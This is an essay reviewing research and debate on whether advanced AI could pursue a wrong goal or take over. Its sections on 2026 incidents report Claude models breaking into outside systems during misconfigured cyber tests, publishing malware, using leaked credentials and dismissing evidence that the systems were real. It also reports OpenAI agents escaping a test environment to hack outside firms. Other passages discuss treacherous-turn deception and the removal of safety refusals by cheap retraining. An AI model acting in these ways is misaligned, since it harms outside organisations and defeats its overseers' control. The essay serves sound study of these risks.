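In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

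Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the scatter. For some questions, a long argument could plausibly support several wrong answers and a short one only one. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in most cases.

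The results for model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, errors became more incoherent with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3's errors also became more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3's did not.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 example paths. Each model then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from new starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

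MIRI fears the reverse order, in which an AI becomes very capable before it has acquired the right goal. But every example path in the experiment led toward the correct point, so the models had little opportunity to learn a different goal. Companies can't supply examples of human welfare that are so consistently correct.

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. If the objective is wrong, better training makes a model pursue it more reliably, and the remaining error becomes almost entirely bias. The coding models that learned to exploit flawed scoring are an example.

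### How a better model can look less coherent

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalyzed the data in October and found a problem with the results on model size. Those results used a multiple-choice format, in which the formula counts nearly all of a model's error on a question as variance whenever its most common answer is correct. A model that chooses the correct answer eight times out of nine therefore scores 1.0, the maximum, while one that chooses the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

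Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of times the model departs from its own most common answer, divided by the number of times it misses the correct one. Consider two invented models that answer ten questions ten times each:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong, with the same answer | 5 | 1 |
| Other questions | 5, right 6 times out of 10 | 9, right 9 times out of 10 |
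| Departures from its usual answer | 20 | 9 |
| Wrong answers | 70 | 19 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.29 | 0.47 |

The stronger model changes its answer less than half as often as the weaker one, but its error-incoherence is higher because most of the consistent mistakes are gone.

Graham and colleagues also applied four ordinary measures of inconsistency, including how often two attempts at a question disagree, to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The larger models were thus more consistent in the everyday sense, and these data do not support the conjecture that getting smarter makes a system a hotter mess.

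The original measurement still has some meaning, since Hägele and colleagues set out to study the makeup of errors, not their number. If consistent mistakes disappear first, that is mildly good news. The objection also only slightly weakens the finding about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, so rising accuracy can't explain why their errors on those questions were more scattered.

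### What test answers reveal about long-term aims

Bias on a test is weak evidence that a model has a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a misconception about chemistry, which doesn't mean it has a goal of making that answer true. Similarly, RobertM's LessWrong critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the small imitation optimizers missed their target because they lacked ability, so their failures don't show what a capable system would try to do.

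RobertM mainly objects that the paper gives "incoherence" a technical meaning and then draws conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. A superintelligence could have tiny errors, almost all of them variance, like the last system in the first table, and still dominate humanity. One of the paper's researchers replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply about superintelligence. The team later revised the blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

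The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave over time amount to optimizing a fixed goal. RobertM answers, with a passage written by Claude, that only a tiny fraction of possible behaviors produce grammatical English either, yet language models do it very well. Goertzel made much the same objection to SIAI's argument about random minds. Companies are also deliberately training systems to persist at long and difficult tasks.

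Real inconsistency in individual decisions can hide a consistent direction. Imagine a system that should stay where it is but takes 100 independent steps, each one meter to the right with a probability of 60 percent or one meter to the left with a probability of 40 percent. For a single step, bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.96, so error-incoherence is 0.96. After 100 steps, the system is on average 20 meters to the right, bias² is 400 and variance is 96, so error-incoherence is only 0.19. Someone who tested only single steps would therefore see what looked like accidents, even though the final position would look like the result of a goal.

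Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with length, which is evidence that their models had no strong bias of this kind in those tasks. But the tasks offered little incentive for such a bias, because the questions had fixed answers and the software repairs had fixed tests. Measuring bias requires a known target, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals.

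Deception is the hardest case, because an AI planning the treacherous turn that Bostrom describes would make no revealing errors on an ordinary test. Its eventual betrayal would count as bias under the framework, but only if someone could safely observe the situation in which it occurred. The evidence in *The Hot Mess of AI* is therefore relevant to how models fail when they try to do a task, but hardly relevant to MIRI's claim that good behavior from a weak system proves little.

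### Consistency in newer models

Graham and colleagues suspected that many reported inconsistencies come from unclear questions or from choices a model has no reason to care about. They wrote 175 questions meant to avoid both problems and asked each of 16 commercial models every question 20 times. One question was what the model would do if it discovered a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely give answers from two different groups.

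The commercial models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, rarely contradicted themselves. They averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete agreement. Individual models gave a single position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. These questions mostly had clear answers that developers train models to give, so the result is weaker evidence about behavior on difficult tasks. Consistently good answers also don't establish what a model would do if it found such an opportunity.

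The same test gave very different results for models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Training on insecure computer code, for example, can make a model express hostile views on unrelated subjects. Graham and colleagues found that one such model's answers contained the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question, and that it described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. Another model, trained on details matching Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

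These models say alarming things, but they don't behave like agents with one wrong goal, which makes them weaker evidence for the Scary Idea. Their inconsistency is only weak evidence against it, because the narrow training may cause that inconsistency. When the researchers mixed ordinary examples into the training data of two other models, which had learned a political slant, consistency returned to normal. A company's full training process is much closer to that mixture than to narrow training alone.

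Long tasks show more scatter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service and general assistant tasks, five times per task. Accuracy improved a great deal over that period, but consistency improved very little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Part of the explanation may lie in the measure, which gives each task the score

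(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of successful attempts. An agent that always fails scores 1, just like one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. A weak model can therefore be very consistent by being hopeless.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents chose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. An AI could vary its actions in this way and still pursue the same goal, just as a good poker player bluffs unpredictably but is always trying to win.

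*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes failures that look more like accidents. Across 11 families of frontier models, agents that could do a task sometimes drifted from the sequence of tools that successful attempts tended to use. The drift was gradual and came from randomness in how models generate text, not from a single early mistake.

Difficult surroundings make the strongest agents less consistent, according to *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026). When researchers added hazards to tasks, the average pass rate of the five best models fell from 92.9 to 46.3 percent, and the spread between GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts grew from 9 to 27 points. Even so, every model that made four attempts lost more tasks by failing all four than by failing only some. Many of the new failures were therefore consistent, but they reflected a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

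### When Claude entered real systems

Four incidents involving Anthropic's models are hard to classify as either a wrong goal or an accident. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents, in which the models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly and left them connected. The models also ran without the safeguards used in the public versions. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

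In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that were checking new software, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database. It also looked for money to help with its plan, as Omohundro argued a chess robot would.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it no longer trusted that explanation. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly wrote that the evidence came from real systems after only 1 percent of its actions. Otherwise, it explained the evidence away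 or did not address whether the systems were real.

The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs that the situation was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, and in 22 percent of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software instead.

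A reminder to stay within the exercise also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its turn, and in 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked the same company in all four of its runs. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realized that the internet was real. Its stopping may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays from similar points.

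The internal model's behavior looks like variance, because small differences decided whether it stopped. Mythos 5 repeatedly misread the evidence in ways that allowed it to continue, so its errors leaned heavily in one direction and added up. Its behavior shows that a model can reason badly about its situation and still pursue a task very persistently, unlike an operator distracted by poetry.

However, the models persisted in order to complete the exercise they were assigned. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no attempt to hide the actions and no coordination with other agents. It was judging its own models, though it has also given METR access for an independent investigation. If Anthropic's account is right, the incidents show that a model can do serious harm by following a plan, even without the lasting alien goal that MIRI expects.

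In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it is uncertain how often they would do the same on a real network.

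## Whether the scenario deserves priority in safety work

The people who investigate incidents like these have limited time, and an hour they spend on superintelligence is an hour they can't spend on fraud, surveillance or ordinary software faults. Someone who thinks a takeover could happen may still want them to spend most of their hours on something else. The choice depends on how probable a takeover is, how much worse it would be than other disasters, how much extra work would reduce the danger, and what attention to it costs. As a rough formula,

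value of extra work = *p* × *L* × *r* − *C*

where *p* is the probability of a takeover, *L* is the loss if it happens, *r* is the share of the risk that the extra work removes, and *C* is the harm that follows from neglecting other problems. People on both sides often argue about one of these quantities as if it settled the matter. But someone can regard extinction as the worst possible outcome and still put her money elsewhere, because she doubts that anyone knows how to make it less likely.

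### Misuse, medicine and data

Goertzel ranked the scenario low because he thought hard takeoffs were too poorly understood to plan around and that acting on the fear would do great harm. In the 2010 post that IEET republished, he argued that anyone who fully believed the Scary Idea should not build AGI systems, or even publish theory about how to build them, until somebody finds a provably good design. He thought people would die because new cures would be delayed. He wrote that anyone who avoids creating beneficial AGI over speculative concerns is "killing my grandma", in reply to commenters who had brought up the Holocaust.

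That harm comes from stopping AGI research, which is only one possible response to the danger. Studying how to control a model doesn't delay a cure, and might bring it forward if doctors will use only systems they trust. Goertzel's distinction between misuse and takeover is also less clear than his ranking suggests. In the same post, he warns that "nasty people" might hastily create a superhuman AGI that does bad things "of its own volition". People who worry about that kind of misuse therefore have a reason to work on control too.

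Benthall wanted to redirect the effort for another reason. He concluded that if hardware and data limit the growth of intelligence more than algorithms do, AI researchers may not be best placed to reduce the danger. Regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more. He expected many AI systems to compete for these resources, with no single system in charge.

Benthall's advice is useful even to people who reject his model. A government that knows who is buying enormous amounts of computing power can look for monopolies and mass surveillance, and can also notice a system acquiring hardware for itself. Benthall offered data policy as an alternative to worrying about superintelligence, but some of the people most worried about it now want controls on hardware as well.

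### The charge of distraction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, objected in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could cause human extinction but consider it extremely unlikely. They want regulators and researchers to focus on mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effect of AI on workers.

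Critics who call the scenario a red herring argue mainly that attention is limited, since governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can't study every danger. They give the example of rules restricting the open release of AI models, which make sense if the aim is to prevent an autonomous AI from spreading across networks, but could make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and easier for a few companies to dominate. Likewise, researchers who have to fill in questionnaires about extinction may spend less time checking whether anyone can reproduce their results.

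Richards and colleagues also claim that work on preventing extinction can get in the way of work on known harms, but not the reverse. They give good examples of the first effect but little support for the claim that the reverse doesn't happen. A legislature that has just spent two years on deepfakes and biased hiring software may have no patience left for a law about dangerous training runs.

Another reason they think the world can wait is that today's AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Before it could do without them, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the building of data centers. Each step would be visible and would give people a "checkpoint" at which to intervene. Until all this was automated, a superintelligence would presumably have reason to keep people alive, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that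 produce their oxygen.

This dependence is a good reason to expect some warning, but it protects people only while it lasts. A patient AI could cooperate until the factories were finished, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. A checkpoint also helps only if someone is willing to stop there. Several biologists recently did stop. They had been working toward "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones and which immune systems might not recognize, but they published a warning and abandoned the work. To do the same, AI companies would have to give up much more money while their competitors were automating the same factories.

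Richards and colleagues also argue that if AI researchers really believed in the danger, they would want to stop all AI research at once, yet most keep working. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their companies' most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

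The Noema article is less dismissive than its title. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue, especially work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation that no engineer intended. They object to calling extinction a *global priority*, and they think people can justify the useful parts of the research without mentioning it.

### Nielsen's argument about power

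Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute takes the danger very seriously but wants different priorities. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that artificial superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it would confer, whether a person or the machine itself uses that power.

Nielsen starts from his own version of Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which holds that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to kill more than 90 percent of humanity. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen's main candidate is a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola that people can spread without symptoms. Without AI, such a discovery might take centuries or never happen, but a superintelligence could greatly speed it up.

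Nielsen expects that training AIs to refuse to help will fail as a protection, for three reasons. Armies, and many people who value open inquiry, will want systems that don't refuse. The techniques for building a well-behaved system also make it cheaper to build a badly behaved one. Finally, people can remove the refusals. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Aligning one company's system would therefore not protect the world from other systems.

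Nielsen compares the problem to fire. Safety from fire depends on building codes, sprinklers and fire departments, so nobody can achieve it just by designing a safer match. He cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it.

Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment research may bring the danger closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Paul Christiano, a researcher who worried about AI risk, began developing the technique in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this training made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most quickly adopted consumer products in history. Its success helped start a race toward superintelligence. Nielsen calls this kind of work "market-supplied safety". Companies will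 pay for it anyway because it improves their products, so he thinks an extra researcher should nearly always work on governance, on society's defenses or on slowing AI down.

Nielsen says "emphatically" that he isn't claiming AI will stay under control, and he rejects several of the usual reassurances. He argues that people will build AIs that pursue their own ends because such AIs will be profitable, and that governments have already trusted machines with terrible decisions. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear missiles if its leaders were dead. He complains that people who find a rogue AI implausible go on to dismiss every other way superintelligence could end in catastrophe.

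The history of ChatGPT shows that a safety technique can increase demand for the product it makes safer. It doesn't show that the technique did more harm than good, since companies had every reason to find another way to make chatbots polite. Nielsen's argument about the market also applies better to some alignment work than to the rest. Customers quickly notice when a chatbot insults them, so companies fix it, but customers can't tell if a model would behave well for years and then turn against them once it had real power. Looking for this fault would cost a company money and might give it a reason to delay its own product, so the market will probably supply too little of that research.

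Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher at the same institute, raised the further objection that if a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world, everything depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only one part of making superintelligence safe, and that the focus on it has so far probably hastened such an outcome. But he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated" and says he wishes he knew what people should do instead.

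### The case for starting early

People who give the scenario high priority usually begin with the size of the loss. A takeover that ended in extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. It would also be permanent, because nobody would be left to rebuild and write better rules, as survivors can after a war or a pandemic.

Those who would give the scenario priority also argue that preparation takes time. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell responds to Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell asks readers to imagine that astronomers have found a large asteroid that will hit Earth in 2069. He argues that people would not wait until 2068 to start work, because they could not know in advance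 how long a solution would take. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because companies are already spending heavily to build more capable AI. To Russell, this is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

Richards and colleagues use an asteroid to make the opposite point. A large impact could wipe out humanity, and one has happened before, but governments spend little on preventing the next one because it is so improbable and other problems are more pressing. Both arguments are sound because Russell's asteroid is already on its way, while nobody has seen the other one. Whether superintelligence is more like the first or the second depends on *p*, which neither comparison helps to estimate.

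An asteroid is also easier to prepare for than AI. Engineers who started in 2019 would know what they had to deflect. Researchers in 2010 did not know what kind of AI anyone would build, and some prepared for machines with explicit written goals. That uncertainty was once a reason to wait, but it is a much weaker one now that companies have built powerful systems that researchers can examine and some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher within about a year.

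Russell replies to several other dismissals. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet people still control whether chimpanzees survive. Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to deal with any serious risk. Russell answers that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, so it can't be a reason to tell them to stop.

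Russell's reply to those who stress the benefits of AI also applies to Goertzel's point about his grandmother. Russell argues that people will lose AI's benefits if they don't deal with its risks, as happened with nuclear power. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, careful safety work that prevented one would bring cures sooner.

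Russell shows convincingly that these dismissals are bad arguments, but refuting them doesn't make a takeover probable. He ends by complaining that skeptics have not explained why superintelligent AI will "necessarily" remain under human control. They don't need to show that control is certain. If they could show that the AI would remain under control in 999 cases out of 1,000, many governments would reasonably turn to other problems first.

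### How the ranking depends on the numbers

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two programs. The first protects people against terrorists who use AI. Without it, there is a 20 percent chance of attacks that kill 10 million people, and the program removes 5 percent of that risk. It therefore saves

0.2 × 10,000,000 × 0.05 = 100,000

expected lives. The second program aims to prevent a takeover that would kill all 8 billion people. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows how many expected lives the second program saves under different assumptions.

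| Chance of a takeover | Work removes 0.01% of the risk | Work removes 0.1% of the risk | Work removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| 10% | 80,000 | 800,000 | 8 million |

The takeover program is better in only three of the nine cases. A tenfold change in the usefulness of the work matters as much as a tenfold change in the probability of a takeover, though people argue about the probability far more often. A high probability doesn't automatically favor technical research, since MIRI puts the risk above 90 percent and asks governments for a halt.

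The remaining term, *C*, can reverse the ranking. If publicity about a takeover drew so many people away from counterterrorism that the chance of the attacks rose from 20 to 21 percent, expected deaths would rise by 100,000. The takeover program would then do more harm than good in six of the nine cases. Nielsen's argument is more radical. If a particular alignment project speeds up the danger, its *r* is negative, and the project does more harm the more probable a catastrophe is.

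The table counts only people alive today. If the foundation also counted a hundred future generations of the same size, every figure in the table would be about 100 times larger, and the takeover program would win in eight cases out of nine. The terrorist attacks would leave enough survivors for those generations to be born.

A well-known problem with counting future lives this way is that guesses about tiny probabilities can decide the result. Suppose someone expects 10 quadrillion people to live in the future if humanity survives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million expected lives, a hundred times as many as the program against terrorism. But nobody can tell a reduction of one in a billion from no reduction, or from a small increase. Someone else could say that delaying AI raises the chance of extinction by two in a billion, because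 AI might have prevented some other disaster, and the same arithmetic would favor developing AI faster.

Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. They note that anyone who really reasoned this way would become a monk. If a loss is infinite, the expected loss is also infinite at any probability above zero, so evidence about how likely the loss is makes no difference.

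The objection works well against people who fall back on saying the risk isn't zero, as Anna Salamon did in Goertzel's account of the Rutgers class. Benthall attributes a similar argument to an earlier piece by Russell, that the mere possibility is grave "however unlikely" it is. But the objection doesn't work against someone with reasons to estimate the risk at 5 or 10 percent, since people routinely take precautions against much less likely dangers.

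### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

The size of *C* depends partly on what people do when they hear about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

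Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of The New York Times. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

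| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. Only one number in the other three rows is negative, whereas most would be if the headlines had also distracted people. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so some results would look striking by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 in the first study were clearly significant. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in every group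 still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about the distraction that worries Richards and colleagues. A participant can give both dangers a higher rating, but a ministry can't send the same inspectors to two places at once. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

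People who set agendas have certainly discussed the risk of extinction from AI. *Big bang, low bar* reports that by November 2023 it had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, while the editors of Nature were urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. But attention to one danger may bring in money and staff that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to track the budgets and staff of particular agencies over several years.

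Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That is sensible advice for a debate, but funders still have to decide how to divide their budgets between current and future risks.

Opinion polls are limited evidence of how much priority people would give to AI extinction risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the exact wording of the 2023 statement. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70 percent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent did. The groups and dates differ, and both surveys came before the large advances of the past two years. More importantly, nobody asked the respondents what they would give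 up, and a person can agree that AI extinction risk, pandemics and nuclear war should all be priorities without ranking them.

Researchers also disagree about the risk. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. At that probability, with 8 billion lives at stake, a program against AI takeover would match the invented program against terrorism if it removed one part in 4,000 of the risk, and beat it if it removed more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible. Another said that the most pressing risk at present was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and a third thought the mistake was to expect the danger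 to come from a rogue AI when slow damage to society was more likely.

### What the companies proposed in 2026

In 2026 the people building the most advanced AI systems began asking for ways to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an incident that helped persuade some of them. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its training.

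A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It explains that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, in which each competitor gains by going ahead whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone held back.

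As the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories want to prepare for a slowdown and are not asking for one now. People with very different estimates of *p* can support this, because even those who think the scenario is unlikely may want the ability to slow AI development. A government could also use that ability if terrorists turned out to be a bigger danger than the AI itself.

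Amodei went further in two essays, published on September 12 and November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, because authoritarian states might then build it first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view the danger depends mostly on how people build AI, which amounts to saying that *r* is large. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the five rules he wants Congress to impose on companies at or near the frontier:

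1. They must assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government or licensed outside testers must examine the models, with the power to block both release and further training.
3. Outside evaluators must work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. A company must wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
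5. When a model passes a certain level of ability without matching progress in safety and security, the company may not train or deploy it.

Anthropic has also taken some steps on its own, which Amodei calls experiments. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

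The pause in releases addresses people misusing the models, which was Goertzel's main worry in 2010, while the waiting period is aimed at the hard takeoff. The waiting period would have little effect on ordinary progress but would slow a runaway a great deal. If a company normally needs 120 days to produce a new generation, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12 percent and a 90-day wait by at most 75 percent. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. But if self-improvement cut the cycle to ten days, a 14-day wait could more than double it, and a 90-day wait could make it ten times as long.

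David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and startups can't. He also said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. According to Parekh, the rules would not apply to those models, though a startup that caught up with the leaders would have to pay to comply. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

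Other critics distrust the source of the warnings. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November plan partly meets this objection, since it would let the government block models. Still, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see the delays as a great sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company also faces mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it once counted as its closest ally.

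In a memo published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control". These warnings are some evidence that the danger is real, because the people giving them have seen models that outsiders haven't. The evidence is weaker, though, because their companies benefit when people believe their products are immensely powerful. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September.

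### Work that both sides can support

Some safety work is worth doing whether the main danger is a person or a machine. Most of the examples below come from people who disagree about how likely a takeover is.

| Work | If people misuse AI | If an AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained network | Thieves can't run the model without its safeguards | The model finds it harder to copy itself elsewhere |
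| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | A terrorist can't easily buy the parts of a virus | Neither can an AI or someone it has persuaded |
| Detecting manipulation | Fewer people fall for scams | Employees are more likely to report a model that pressures them |
| Keeping AI out of nuclear command | A flawed program can't start a war | A capable one can't either |
| Outside evaluators with access to internal models | A company can't easily hide weak safeguards | Someone independent may notice dangerous behavior before release |

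Richards and colleagues explicitly support the work on manipulation and expect everyone to agree about nuclear weapons. Nielsen would probably approve of most of the list because it builds defenses outside the AI companies, and he considers slowing AI down useful. Goertzel's program of studying early AGIs also fits the list, although he rejects halting development in advance over speculative dangers.

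The agreement ends when a measure reduces one danger but increases another, and the open release of model weights is the hardest case. Esvelt's experiment is a strong argument against releasing the most capable models, since anyone can remove their safeguards cheaply. Richards and colleagues fear that restrictions would protect monopolies and reduce transparency. Nielsen takes Esvelt's result seriously but is "somewhat reluctantly" in favor of open frontier models, because outsiders can test them much more aggressively than a company tests its own. A company can withdraw a chatbot the day it discovers a fault, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.
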